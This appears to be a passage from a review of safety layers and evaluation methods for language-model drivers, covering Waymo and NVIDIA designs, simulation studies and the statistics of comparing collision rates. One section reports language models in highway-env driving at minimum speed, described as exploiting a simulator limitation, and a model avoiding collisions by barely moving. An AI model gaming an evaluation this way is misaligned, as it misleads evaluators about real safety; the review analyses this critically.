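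The switching condition also covers only a short distance ahead, because the network's path is 12.5 m long. At 15 m/s, the highest speed the second planner allows, the car travels that far in 0.8 seconds, but it needs 14 m to stop at the planner's maximum braking of 8 m/s². A handover could therefore come too late for braking alone to prevent a crash. The paper gives no separate condition for switching back, so the system might alternate between planners, as in the earlier example.

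### How companies divide the work

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, comes closest to the division the review recommends. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, and a slower vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. The full-size models are too large to run on board, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

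Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The company gives the vision-language model only an advisory role because such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own.

Waymo's design doesn't fully fit the fourth view. The vision-language model's output helps shape the path, even though it doesn't determine it. The validation layer is also partly learned, which makes it harder to inspect than a list of rules such as SafetyNet's. In the 2025 description, the decoder that generates the path also generates signals for validating it, so a mistake in the decoder could affect both the path and those signals.

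Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering commands. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its head start, and that the debate remains open.

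NVIDIA, by contrast, lets a language-based model produce the path. Its Alpamayo models take in camera images and output both a written explanation and a trajectory. Kani explains in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI driving system alongside a "classical safety stack". NVIDIA's wider safety system, Halos, includes a guardrail for AI models, which NVIDIA describes as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

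This broadly follows the Simplex pattern, with a language-based model as the advanced controller. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a simpler system when confidence is low. Simplex instead switches based only on whether the baseline controller could still recover. The difference matters because a model can be confident and wrong. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo but doesn't give their criteria or explain when Alpamayo gets control back.

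NVIDIA's documents also differ on whether Alpamayo runs in the car. A product page states that it "is deployed" on the end-to-end side of the driving software, but a technical summary updated in August 2026 calls the models "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Most likely, smaller models trained from the large ones do the driving, as at Waymo. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduces a model designed for this purpose, Alpamayo 2 Edge. It has 2 billion parameters, against 34 billion for the largest Alpamayo model, and writes out its reasoning only when a situation requires it.

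| | Waymo | NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the language-based model | Advises the planner | Produces the path |
| What checks the path | Separate validation layer, partly learned | Parallel rule-based system |
| In use now | Driverless taxis | Driver assistance with human supervision |
| Not given in these documents | How often the layer rejects a path | The switching condition and the way back |

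Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-testing body, gave the CLA its top safety rating. That rating covers the whole car, including crash protection and emergency braking, so it doesn't isolate the parallel system's contribution. Similarly, Waymo's safety record is evidence about its complete system and doesn't isolate the effect of the validation layer.

The driverless version of the Mercedes system is still only planned. Customers can buy a Level 2 system, which a human driver has to supervise. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco, October 2026) reported that the system had launched in China and North America and would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. Mercedes and NVIDIA also plan Level 4 "robolimousines", which would drive themselves within set conditions without needing anyone ready to take over, but the announcement gives no models or dates (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and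 NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). None of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's hardware was a full commercial service in October 2026, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

### A language model as the checker

The roles can also be reversed, so that a language model checks another planner. In *HighwayLLM*, Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah (2024) trained a small network by trial and error to choose between moving left, moving right and staying in lane. A conventional formula controlled the speed. The language model received the same traffic situation and made a choice without seeing the network's. The car changed lanes only if the two agreed.

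In simulated motorway traffic based on German recordings, the average number of collisions fell 93%, from 3.84 to 0.28, and average speed rose from 101 to 111 km/h. The paper doesn't state how many runs or what distance these averages cover, so they can't be converted into a collision rate.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model's judgement. Any second opinion reduces lane changes under this rule. A random choice among the three actions would agree with only a third of the network's lane changes, so it would also prevent many collisions if most of them happened during lane changes. Comparing the language model with a random veto that blocked the same number of lane changes would show how much its judgement contributed. The rise in speed is indirect evidence that the model did more than hold the car back.

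Staying in lane is a reasonable default on a flowing motorway, but dangerous when the lane is blocked and the network is right to swerve. The check took 2.89 seconds on average. In the earlier Simplex example, a module that slow would need a gap of about 139 m to the stationary queue, almost four times the gap needed by one that checks every 0.1 seconds.

Yildirim and colleagues also tried letting the language model plan the path for the lane change the network had chosen. Collisions averaged 2.0, fewer than with the network and speed formula alone but seven times as many as when the model could only agree or disagree. The two versions differ in other ways, including whether the formula controlled the speed, but the result fits the view that a language model is more useful for judging a manoeuvre than for working out its geometry.

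### When the judgement can't wait

The main objection to the fourth view is that some situations require a language model's understanding at the moment of decision. Waymo itself gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The car has to interpret each gesture in context, and each may reverse the one before. A model that updates a driving preference only every few seconds would help little in that situation.

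Other rare situations leave more time. In another of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear. A fast planner could treat the free space as safe, while the vision-language model can prompt it to turn around or take another route. A burning vehicle is usually visible from far away, so the model can help even if it is slow. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many rare situations resemble the fire rather than the police officer example, and neither company's documents include a count.

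A handover based on confidence strengthens the objection. Confidence is likely to be lowest in unusual situations, so the evaluator that Huang describes would tend to remove the reasoning model when its general knowledge matters most. The simpler system can often stop safely and wait, but stopping is the wrong response on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. The simpler system may not recognize these situations unless somebody has written a rule for them.

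The faster replies described earlier also weaken the review's main reason for keeping language models away from direct control. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in urban road tests of an early Alpamayo model. It says Alpamayo 2 Edge, running on the company's in-car computer, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path. Cui and colleagues themselves report 180 to 320 milliseconds for an experimental onboard model in parking trials. That model succeeded 95% of the time at choosing a space and 86% of the time at following driving instructions.

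There is some evidence that reasoning while driving helps. NVIDIA reports that the early Alpamayo model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, and that close encounters in closed-loop simulation fell by 35%. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, and a close encounter is not a collision, but the tests measure the model's performance in immediate control, which the fourth view would rule out.

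Model size remains a problem for immediate control. In NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo model 0.433 and an earlier 10-billion-parameter one 0.414. Even the smallest of these is five times the size of the model built for the car. A developer who wants an answer within a fifth of a second currently has to use a much smaller model than those that reason best about unfamiliar scenes. A model that only advises can be as large as the connection to the cloud allows.

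## How to compare collision rates with and without the layer

Supporters of all four views cite tests in which a car with a safety layer crashed less often. The layer can cause this drop, but so can a better prompt, a stronger brake or a lucky set of starting positions. A good experiment leaves the layer as the only plausible cause and includes enough runs to rule out chance. Few published tests of language-model drivers do both.

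### Changing only the layer

The basic design is an ablation in which researchers switch only the layer on or off. The model, prompt, seeds, controller and any stored memories must stay the same.

Some layers need the model to answer in a particular form, such as SANDRA's ranked list of three options, so adding a layer can easily change the prompt by accident. The version without the layer should then receive the same prompt and carry out the model's first choice. If the layer's fail-safe action brakes harder than any command the model can choose, as SANDRA's strengthened "slower" command did, the comparison also partly measures the effect of harder braking. Both versions should have the stronger command.

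Reusing a seed gives both versions the same starting conditions, but the runs diverge once the layer changes an action and the surrounding cars respond. These later differences are part of the layer's effect, so they are not a flaw in the comparison.

The model also adds randomness, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, controlled for this in tests of a robot arm by also fixing the seed for the model's random choices. Researchers who use a model on a company's servers may not be able to fix the seed, but they can run the test from each start several times and average the results.

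### Adding a silent layer and a rule-only driver

Two further conditions help explain a result. In one, the layer records its vetoes without acting on them, and in the other, a simple program replaces the language model.

| Condition | What chooses the manoeuvre | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Layer off | Language model | Nothing |
| Logging only | Language model | Records its vetoes, but the car ignores them |
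| Layer on | Language model | Enforces its vetoes |
| Rules only | Simple program | Enforces its vetoes |

When the layer only logs, researchers can count how often it flagged a problem before a crash and how often it raised a false alarm, which the collision rate alone does not show. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, and the layer flags a problem beforehand in 36 of them, but also in 300 of the 960 runs that end safely. The layer flags 90% of crashes in advance, but about nine in ten of the runs it would interrupt would have ended safely anyway.

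The logging condition also tests the experiment itself. In a simulator that pauses while the software computes, the car should crash about as often with logging only as with the layer off. Any difference comes from chance or a mistake in the set-up. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) made a similar check on a neural driving system. They repeated 1,198 simulated scenes and got the same result in every one. The check is more important for a language-model driver because it will rarely be so repeatable.

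Researchers cannot tell from a log alone whether a veto would have prevented the crash. An intervention can change the accident or prevent it, so *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes replaying recorded simulator runs with the safety monitor enabled.

A safety layer may also object to a plan without changing what the car does. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road, in which an RSS monitor requested braking. The software gave the original plan a higher score and followed it, and the car had a collision. To find such a fault, researchers need to measure separately whether the layer detects a danger and whether the system enforces its request.

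Logging also works on real vehicles. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a rule-based program drove an electric van while the models under test only received the recorded observations, so all the models faced identical scenes. A pedestrian dummy was hidden behind another vehicle in six runs and absent in three control runs.

One model's perfect collision-free rate was misleading. The model made only 2.3% progress in the control runs, which had no pedestrian, so it had avoided collisions by barely moving. Extra training raised another model's collision-free rate from 56% to 74%, but its rate of unnecessary braking in the control runs also rose, to 13%.

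The rule-only driver tests whether the language model contributes anything. This driver could stay in its lane and follow the car ahead, with the same safety layer on top. If it does as well as the language-model driver on every measure, the test provides no reason to include the model. This control matters most when conventional code already does much of the driving. In the traffic simulation of *Sustained Heterogeneity*, for example, the model's requested speed passes through a standard car-following formula before it affects the car, so the formula may be partly responsible for the absence of collisions.

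### Deciding what to count beforehand

Researchers should choose the main measure before the first run, because the definition of a collision can change the result considerably. In Agarwal's main measure, a collision occurred if the object the robot arm was meant to avoid moved more than 1 mm. By that definition, the safety filter reduced collisions by 58%, from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. When Agarwal counted only recorded contact between the robot and the object, the rate fell 76%, from 53.9% to 13.2%. The definition also matters in driving studies. The 89% reduction that Janssen and colleagues reported became 75% once crashes into trees and fences counted.

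The plan should also cover how to count runs with errors, such as the DriveLikeAHuman run in which Wang and colleagues had an error calling the language model. The result depends on whether that run counts as a success, a failure or neither, and the choice is more credible if the researchers make it in advance. Agarwal kept every episode in the total, including those in which the filter was inactive.

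Rules also need testing on scenes their designers have not used. Shu and colleagues added six small checks, each in response to particular incidents. The checks removed 10 incidents from the scenes that prompted them, but none of the 25 incidents in 1,791 other scenes. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) guards against this problem by basing its final decision on fresh scenarios.

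### What the published comparisons changed

Most published comparisons of language-model drivers change more than the layer, and those that don't have other limitations.

| Comparison | Main differences besides the layer | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues against DriveLikeAHuman | Controller, prompt, how often the model decides | 5 runs each |
| SANDRA against DiLu | Prompt, memory, probably the brake | 10 seeds, 3 repeats |
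| SARAD against an ordinary network | Language model's guidance during training | 1 training run each |
| *Sustained Heterogeneity*, three versions of the layer | None reported | 1 seed |
| GuardAD on and off | None reported | About 1,000 video cases, 10 repeats |

DriveLikeAHuman used a simple controller that corrects errors as they arise, whereas Wang and colleagues used one that plans ahead. DriveLikeAHuman also queried its model at every control step, while Wang and colleagues' system did so at every fifth. The average delay was 55.5 seconds for DriveLikeAHuman and 1.7 seconds for Wang and colleagues' system. Any of these differences could affect driving, although the delay would matter only if traffic kept moving while the model computed.

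Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with a version of DiLu that could not store new memories during the test. DiLu's prompt still included examples from past driving, while SANDRA's instead contained three traffic rules and an instruction not to change lanes too often. The comparison can help readers choose between the two complete systems, but it doesn't show how many collisions SANDRA's check prevented, because their prompts also differed.

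A setting unrelated to the filtering method can change the result of a comparison, as it did in Agarwal's study. The new filter had significantly fewer collisions than an older method called OSCBF. But when Agarwal let OSCBF enclose the hazard in a sphere instead of an ellipsoid, its collision rate in one test fell from 31.7% to 25.8%, which was no longer significantly different from the new filter's 22.4%.

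SANDRA's variants provide a cleaner comparison than DiLu because they share a model and a prompt. The version with likely predictions crashed in 5, 8 and 5 of 30 runs in the three traffic settings, while the version with set-based predictions never crashed. But both versions had a check, and the checks predicted over different horizons. Lin and colleagues did not test SANDRA without a check.

SARAD's tests don't isolate the effect of its collision predictor. Wu and colleagues also present only one training run for each configuration, and networks trained from different random starts can differ in how well they drive. The thousands of training episodes don't measure this variation, because each configuration's episodes come from a single network.

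GuardAD comes closest to the right design because Zhang and colleagues used the same driving model with and without the safeguard and kept the settings for generating the model's answers identical. But GuardAD's main accident rates are only predictions.

Its error figures also need care. DriveLM's predicted accident rate of 64.1% varied by only 0.13 percentage points (one standard deviation) across ten repeats. This describes how much the model's answers change when it sees the same videos again. A different sample of 1,000 videos would typically shift the rate by

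$$\sqrt{\frac{0.641 \times 0.359}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, more than ten times as much. GuardAD's 28.5-point reduction is still far too large to be chance. Code-as-Monitor, a safeguard developed for robots, reduced the same model's rate by 1.4 points, which could be.

The physical test provides weaker evidence. Over 20 trials in which a pedestrian suddenly entered the lane, the collision rate was 35% for the human driver, 65% for DriveLM and 40% for DriveLM with GuardAD. Zhang and colleagues scored a recording as a collision if neither DriveLM nor GuardAD output a stop command in the last 2.5 seconds. Adding GuardAD can lower the collision count under this rule but cannot raise it, because extra stops are never penalized.

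### How much SANDRA's counts prove

In the densest four-lane traffic, DiLu crashed in 14 of 30 runs and SANDRA with set-based predictions in none. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this would be if the two systems were equally safe. It treats the 14 crashes as fixed and calculates the probability that chance would place all of them in one group:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{30}{14}}{\binom{60}{14}} \approx 0.00002$$

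Here $\binom{30}{14}$ is the number of ways to choose 14 runs from 30, and the factor of 2 allows for a difference in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. In the lightest traffic, DiLu crashed twice and SANDRA never did, which gives a $p$ of 0.49, so that difference is far from significant.

A small $p$ does not make up for a poor design. If we leave out the DriveLikeAHuman run with the calling error, the comparison by Wang and colleagues has four crashes in four runs against none in five, and $p$ is 0.008. The two systems almost certainly differed in safety, but we can't tell from the test which of their many differences was responsible.

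Hybrid-Driving also tests its rules separately, which measures their effect more directly. In light traffic, the number of collision-free rounds out of 40 rose from 3 to 20 with the rules ($p = 0.00004$). In the densest traffic, it rose from 3 to 6 ($p = 0.48$), so the experiment doesn't establish that the rules helped there.

A record of no collisions also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If a car crashes in a fraction $r$ of runs, the chance of 30 runs in a row without a crash is $(1-r)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

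$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% bound. The usual formula would give a margin of error of zero here, which would wrongly imply certainty that the car never crashes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact methods for rates close to 0 or 1 for this reason. It gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, where the two-sided lower bound on the success rate is only 83.2%.

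The calculation assumes 30 independent runs, but Lin and colleagues used ten seeds three times each. Three runs that start too close to the same car are likely to end the same way. If the repeats added no information, there would be only ten independent runs and the bound would rise to about 26%. The true bound lies between that and the one for 30 runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, also warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

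The repeats also weaken the comparison with DiLu. Each seed could produce at most three crashes, so DiLu's 14 crashes must have come from at least five seeds and could have come from all ten. If the systems were equally safe, either would be equally likely to crash more often on each of those seeds. The probability that the same system crashes more often on all $k$ of them is $2/2^k$, so even without the results for each seed, $p$ must lie between about 0.002 ($k = 10$) and 0.06 ($k = 5$).

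| Traffic | DiLu crashes | SANDRA crashes | $p$ if all 30 runs are independent | $p$ by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.49 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 lanes, density 3 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.00002 | 0.002 to 0.06 |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

No single setting is certain to reach significance, but the settings are more convincing together. The 23 crashes must have come from at least nine combinations of seed and setting. If these combinations are independent, $p$ is at most 0.004. By the same reasoning, SANDRA's two types of prediction give at least seven combinations and a $p$ of at most 0.016. The advantage of the set-based version is therefore probably real, though the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a $p$ of 0.00002. Lin and colleagues list their ten seeds, so other researchers could repeat the runs and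 replace these ranges with exact values.

### Comparing the same start with and without the layer

Both versions started from the same traffic, which a paired analysis takes into account and Fisher's test does not. Some starts are so easy that both versions finish safely, and some are so bad that both crash. These starts don't show which version is safer, so McNemar's test uses only the starts where the outcomes differ.

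Let $b$ be the number of starts where the car crashes only with the layer off, and $c$ the number where it crashes only with the layer on. If the layer has no effect, each of these starts is equally likely to fall into either group, like the toss of a coin. The exact test gives

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{b+c}} \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}$$

with a maximum of 1. Suppose a car crashes from 12 of 100 starts without the layer and from 5 with it. If those 5 starts also led to a crash without the layer, then $b$ is 7, $c$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.016. If they are 5 different starts, $b$ is 12, $c$ is 5 and $p$ is 0.14. The collision rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the layer has caused five new crashes. This is why papers should publish $b$ and $c$ as well as the two rates. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot study with matched seeds and starting positions, defines both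 counts and uses them in its tests.

In GuardAD's physical experiment, DriveLM had 13 collisions in 20 trials without GuardAD and 8 in 20 with it. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives $p = 0.20$. Both versions used the same recordings and GuardAD could not add collisions, so five trials must have ended in a collision only without GuardAD ($b = 5$) and none only with it ($c = 0$). The paired test then gives $p = 0.06$, which is stronger evidence but still not significant.

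Shu and colleagues give the best driving example of a paired design, although their planner is a camera-based neural network, not a language model. They ran it on 3,625 simulated scenes of 5 seconds each, first alone and then with a few basic rules. The rules made the car wait when it was standing still, stop behind other vehicles and stay on the road the planner had detected.

| Version | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a collision or road exit | Mean score |
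|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11 | 103 | 0.936 |
| Basic rules added | 10 | 90 | 0.924 |
| Full system | 7 | 45 | 0.957 |

With the basic rules, collisions fell from 11 to 10, which is no evidence of an effect. The full system's fall from 11 to 7 could also be chance, because $p$ is 0.125 even if the system prevented four collisions and caused none. The basic rules' reduction from 103 to 90 incidents is ambiguous without the paired counts, because $p$ could be anywhere from 0.0002 to about 0.4. The full system's reduction to 45 incidents would be significant under any pairing. But most of the incidents it prevented were road exits, and part of the improvement came from a retrained path planner, so the reduction is not evidence about rules alone.

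Those calculations treat each scene as independent, but the 3,625 scenes came from only 21 recording sessions. Shu and colleagues accounted for this in their analysis of the mean score by using a bootstrap. They drew 21 sessions at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, so some sessions could appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculated the difference in mean score between the two versions, using every scene from the drawn sessions. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For the full system, the gain in mean score was 0.021, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.028.

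The same method would suit SANDRA, with seeds in place of sessions. If DiLu's 14 crashes came from four seeds that crashed all three times and one that crashed twice, the margin of error around its 47% crash rate would be about 30 percentage points, instead of the 18 that 30 independent runs would give. The bootstrap does not work for SANDRA's own rate, because resampling a set of results with no crashes always produces no crashes. Researchers still need the exact bound for that rate.

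The *Minimum Sufficient Communication* study also allows for undetected differences in paired results. Even if two systems had the same outcome in all 3,000 test scenarios, under its method the new one could still be worse by up to 0.23 percentage points.

### How many runs are enough

Thirty runs per version can reveal only very large effects. Even if the layer prevents every crash, the driver without it must crash in at least six of its thirty runs (20%) for Fisher's test to give a $p$ below 0.05. Testing a driver that crashes less often requires more runs.

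A standard formula estimates the number of independent runs needed for each version:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the collision rates without and with the layer. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 2% to 1%,

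$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

| Collision rate without the layer | With the layer | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

Each time the collision rate halves, the required number of runs roughly doubles. *Physical AI* gives a similar example for robots, where distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per version.

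An experiment with 2,300 runs per version is large but possible. If each run lasts 30 seconds and the model decides once a second, the two versions require about 138,000 decisions in total. DriveLM with GuardAD averages 1.77 seconds per decision. At that rate, the experiment would take 68 hours of computing, which researchers can divide among several machines. At DiLu's 5 to 10 seconds per decision, it would take 8 to 16 days.

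Pairing, which means running the driver with and without the layer from the same starts, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the layer halves the collision rate from 2% to 1% and never causes a new crash, about 800 shared starts are enough to detect the difference. If the crashes with and without the layer are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of runs. Repeating the same ten seeds hundreds of times is no substitute for new seeds, because those ten starts may be unusually easy or hard.

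When the number of runs is already fixed, researchers can reverse the calculation to find the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this before deciding whether the test is worth running. In GuardAD's closed-loop test in CARLA, completed routes rose from 8.46% to 12.32%. By the formula, reliably detecting an increase of that size would take about 980 independent routes per version. With far fewer routes, the improvement could easily be chance.

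An ordinary significance test produces too many false positives if researchers check the results after every few runs and stop as soon as they are significant, because each check is another chance for a random difference to cross the threshold. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites one that compared robot systems in 10 to 50 trials and needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures with more than two outcomes. For a driver, one such measure could be the smallest gap during a run, which provides some information even when there is no crash. It can't replace the collision count, though, because a layer may widen ordinary gaps without preventing the rare crash.

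Testing several measures or traffic settings also increases the risk of a false positive. To correct for this with three comparisons, the Holm method multiplies the smallest $p$ by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. For the Fisher results for SANDRA and DiLu, the adjusted $p$-values are 0.00005, 0.02 and 0.49, so the correction matters much less than the repeated seeds.

### Two robot studies that isolate the layer

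Robotics research has better examples of this kind of experiment. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a wheeled robot that followed written instructions to navigate a room. A large model interpreted the instructions, and a small network chose each movement using distances from a laser scanner. A shield replaced any unsafe movement.

The researchers switched off only the shield. The robot had collisions in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%) without the shield and in none of 18 with it. It completed 61.1% of its tasks in both cases. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps, which approximates an intervention rate.

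This design leaves little doubt about what changed, but the experiment is small. Fisher's test gives a $p$ of 0.045, just below the threshold, and no collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The shield's effect on the success rate is even less certain. Both groups succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes, but the test could have missed an increase or decrease of about 30 percentage points.

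The simulated results suggest that a safety layer can substantially lower a robot's success rate even when it rarely intervenes. In one version of the system, built on an existing vision-language-action model, the shield replaced only 1.13% of the robot's actions. It reduced the rate of safety violations from 2.7% to zero, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. In the other three versions, the success rate fell by 0 to 2.4 percentage points.

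In Agarwal's study, a robot arm had to move objects without disturbing a nearby hazard, such as a glass, which was moving in most tests. A filter adjusted the arm's movements to keep it away from the hazard. Each version completed the same 3,744 simulated episodes. Because episodes in the same scene tend to have similar results, Agarwal averaged the differences between versions within each of 17 scenes and tested those averages.

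The filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. Task success was 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it, which was not a significant change. A test with too little data can miss a real difference, though many papers would have concluded from this result that the filter did not reduce task success. Agarwal therefore set a separate standard, before the experiments, for calling two results equivalent. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within 3 percentage points of zero.

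The confidence interval did not fit within the equivalence margin, so Agarwal reports that the study found neither a significant change in task success nor equivalence. The filter may not have reduced task success at all, or it may have reduced it by more than 3 points. The study also reports the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision, a measure on which a robot cannot score well by standing still. That share rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

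In a test on a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.01$, but Agarwal reports only the counts, because there were few episodes and a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it, but there were too few episodes to measure the filter's effect on task completion.

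A driving study could apply the same standard to completed routes. If both versions complete about 60% of their routes, the study would need roughly 4,600 independent runs per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the two completion rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. That is twice as many runs as it would need to detect a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1%.

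## Whether fewer collisions only mean less driving

A safety layer can lower the collision rate by making the car slow down or stop, without improving any of its decisions. A low collision rate therefore means little without a measure of how much the car drove.

Slowing down can still improve safety. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 25 to 20 m/s needs 36% less room to brake. A useful layer should prevent more collisions than a lower speed limit would, without causing unacceptable delay or hard braking.

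### How slow driving pays off in highway-env

The November 2025 study *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* shows that a collision rate can be misleading. It tested two language models as drivers, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, both small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The prompt contained safety rules, but there was no separate safety layer. At each step, the model received only four numbers: the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. Each model drove 100 runs on each of three highway-env roads.

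On the two motorway settings, 72% to 94% of runs ended without a collision. The prompt told the models to aim for about 30 m/s when it was safe, but their speed scores there were only 0.05 to 0.26. The score is

$$\text{speed score} = \frac{\bar{v} - 20}{10}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average speed in m/s, and the researchers cap the result at 0 and 1. The models therefore averaged 20.5 to 22.6 m/s. By default, the simulator's "slower" command cannot set a target below 20 m/s, so Gemma drove at close to the minimum almost all the time. It never changed lanes in any of its 300 runs.

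Driving at the lowest speed made the task easier because the surrounding cars pulled ahead and left the ego vehicle on an emptier road. The researchers describe this as exploiting a limitation of the simulator. On the third road, where traffic merges, Gemma avoided a collision in 75% of runs and Qwen in 31%.

The models also braked when another action would have been better. In one example, the time to collision was 1 second in the current and left lanes and 4 seconds in the right lane. Both models slowed down instead of following the prompt's instruction to prefer the safest lane in such a case.

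The same study includes small neural networks that learned to drive by trial and error, which allows a comparison of speed and safety across several kinds of driver. For some of these networks, a language model scored each move during training as part of the reward. After training, these networks drove without the language model. The results below are for the standard motorway setting, with speeds calculated from the published scores.

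| Driver | Average speed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Network, short training | 28.3 m/s | 37 of 100 |
| Network, longer training | 26.8 m/s | 11 of 100 |
| Network trained with Qwen's scores | 25.0 m/s | 4 of 100 |
| Network trained with Gemma's scores | 23.5 m/s | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen alone | 22.3 m/s | 13 of 100 |
| Gemma alone | 20.7 m/s | 9 of 100 |

Gemma alone had 9 collisions against 11 for the network with longer training, but it also covered less ground. Assuming the runs lasted equally long, Gemma would have had about 11.7 collisions over the network's distance, so its small advantage disappears. In the simplified motorway setting, Gemma's advantage remains after the same adjustment, at 7.7 collisions against 21, though the emptier road may explain part of the difference.

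The table also contains evidence against the objection. Longer training cut the network's collisions by 70% but its average speed by only 5%, so the network must have learned to make better decisions. The two slowest drivers were also not the safest. Both networks trained with a language model's scores were faster than the language models alone and crashed less often. However, these two were among the best of 12 such networks on this road, so their results are probably better than they would have been without luck, and the difference between 4 and 9 collisions could be chance.

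### How much distance SANDRA gave up

The closed-loop tests of SANDRA provide better evidence about a safety layer, because Lin and colleagues report how far the car travelled as well as how often it crashed. SANDRA's checks nearly eliminated collisions, except in the version that used likely predictions without traffic rules. How much less the car travelled depended mainly on whether the check included those rules.

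| Driver | 4 lanes, density 2 | 4 lanes, density 3 | 5 lanes, density 3 | Steps with a fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 116.5 m | 94.8 m | 102.4 m | – |
| Likely prediction | 114.4 m | 93.7 m | 98.7 m | 7% |
| Likely prediction and traffic rules | 84.4 m | 68.4 m | 72.5 m | 25–26% |
| Set-based prediction | 113.6 m | 88.6 m | 86.4 m | 4–8% |
| Set-based prediction and traffic rules | 85.6 m | 70.1 m | 72.2 m | 26–27% |

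When the safety check included traffic rules, the car travelled 26% to 30% less distance than DiLu and used fail-safe braking in about a quarter of all steps. When the check used only set-based prediction, the car travelled 2% less in the lightest traffic, 7% less in the densest four-lane traffic and 16% less on the five-lane road. The lightest traffic is the clearest counterexample to the objection that fewer collisions only mean less driving, because there the car had no collisions, travelled nearly as far as DiLu and used a fail-safe action in only 3.8% of steps.

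These distances are biased, however, because Lin and colleagues averaged only the runs that each driver completed. In the densest four-lane traffic, DiLu crashed in 14 of its 30 runs, so its 94.8 m is the average of the other 16, which probably began with more space ahead. SANDRA's average with set-based prediction covers all 30 runs, including those in which the car had to brake at once to avoid a crash. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate how much the layer slowed the car.

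This bias could account for the whole 7% loss. Suppose SANDRA also averaged 94.8 m in the 16 runs that match DiLu's completed ones. Its published average of 88.6 m would then imply an average of 81.5 m in the other 14, which is quite plausible.

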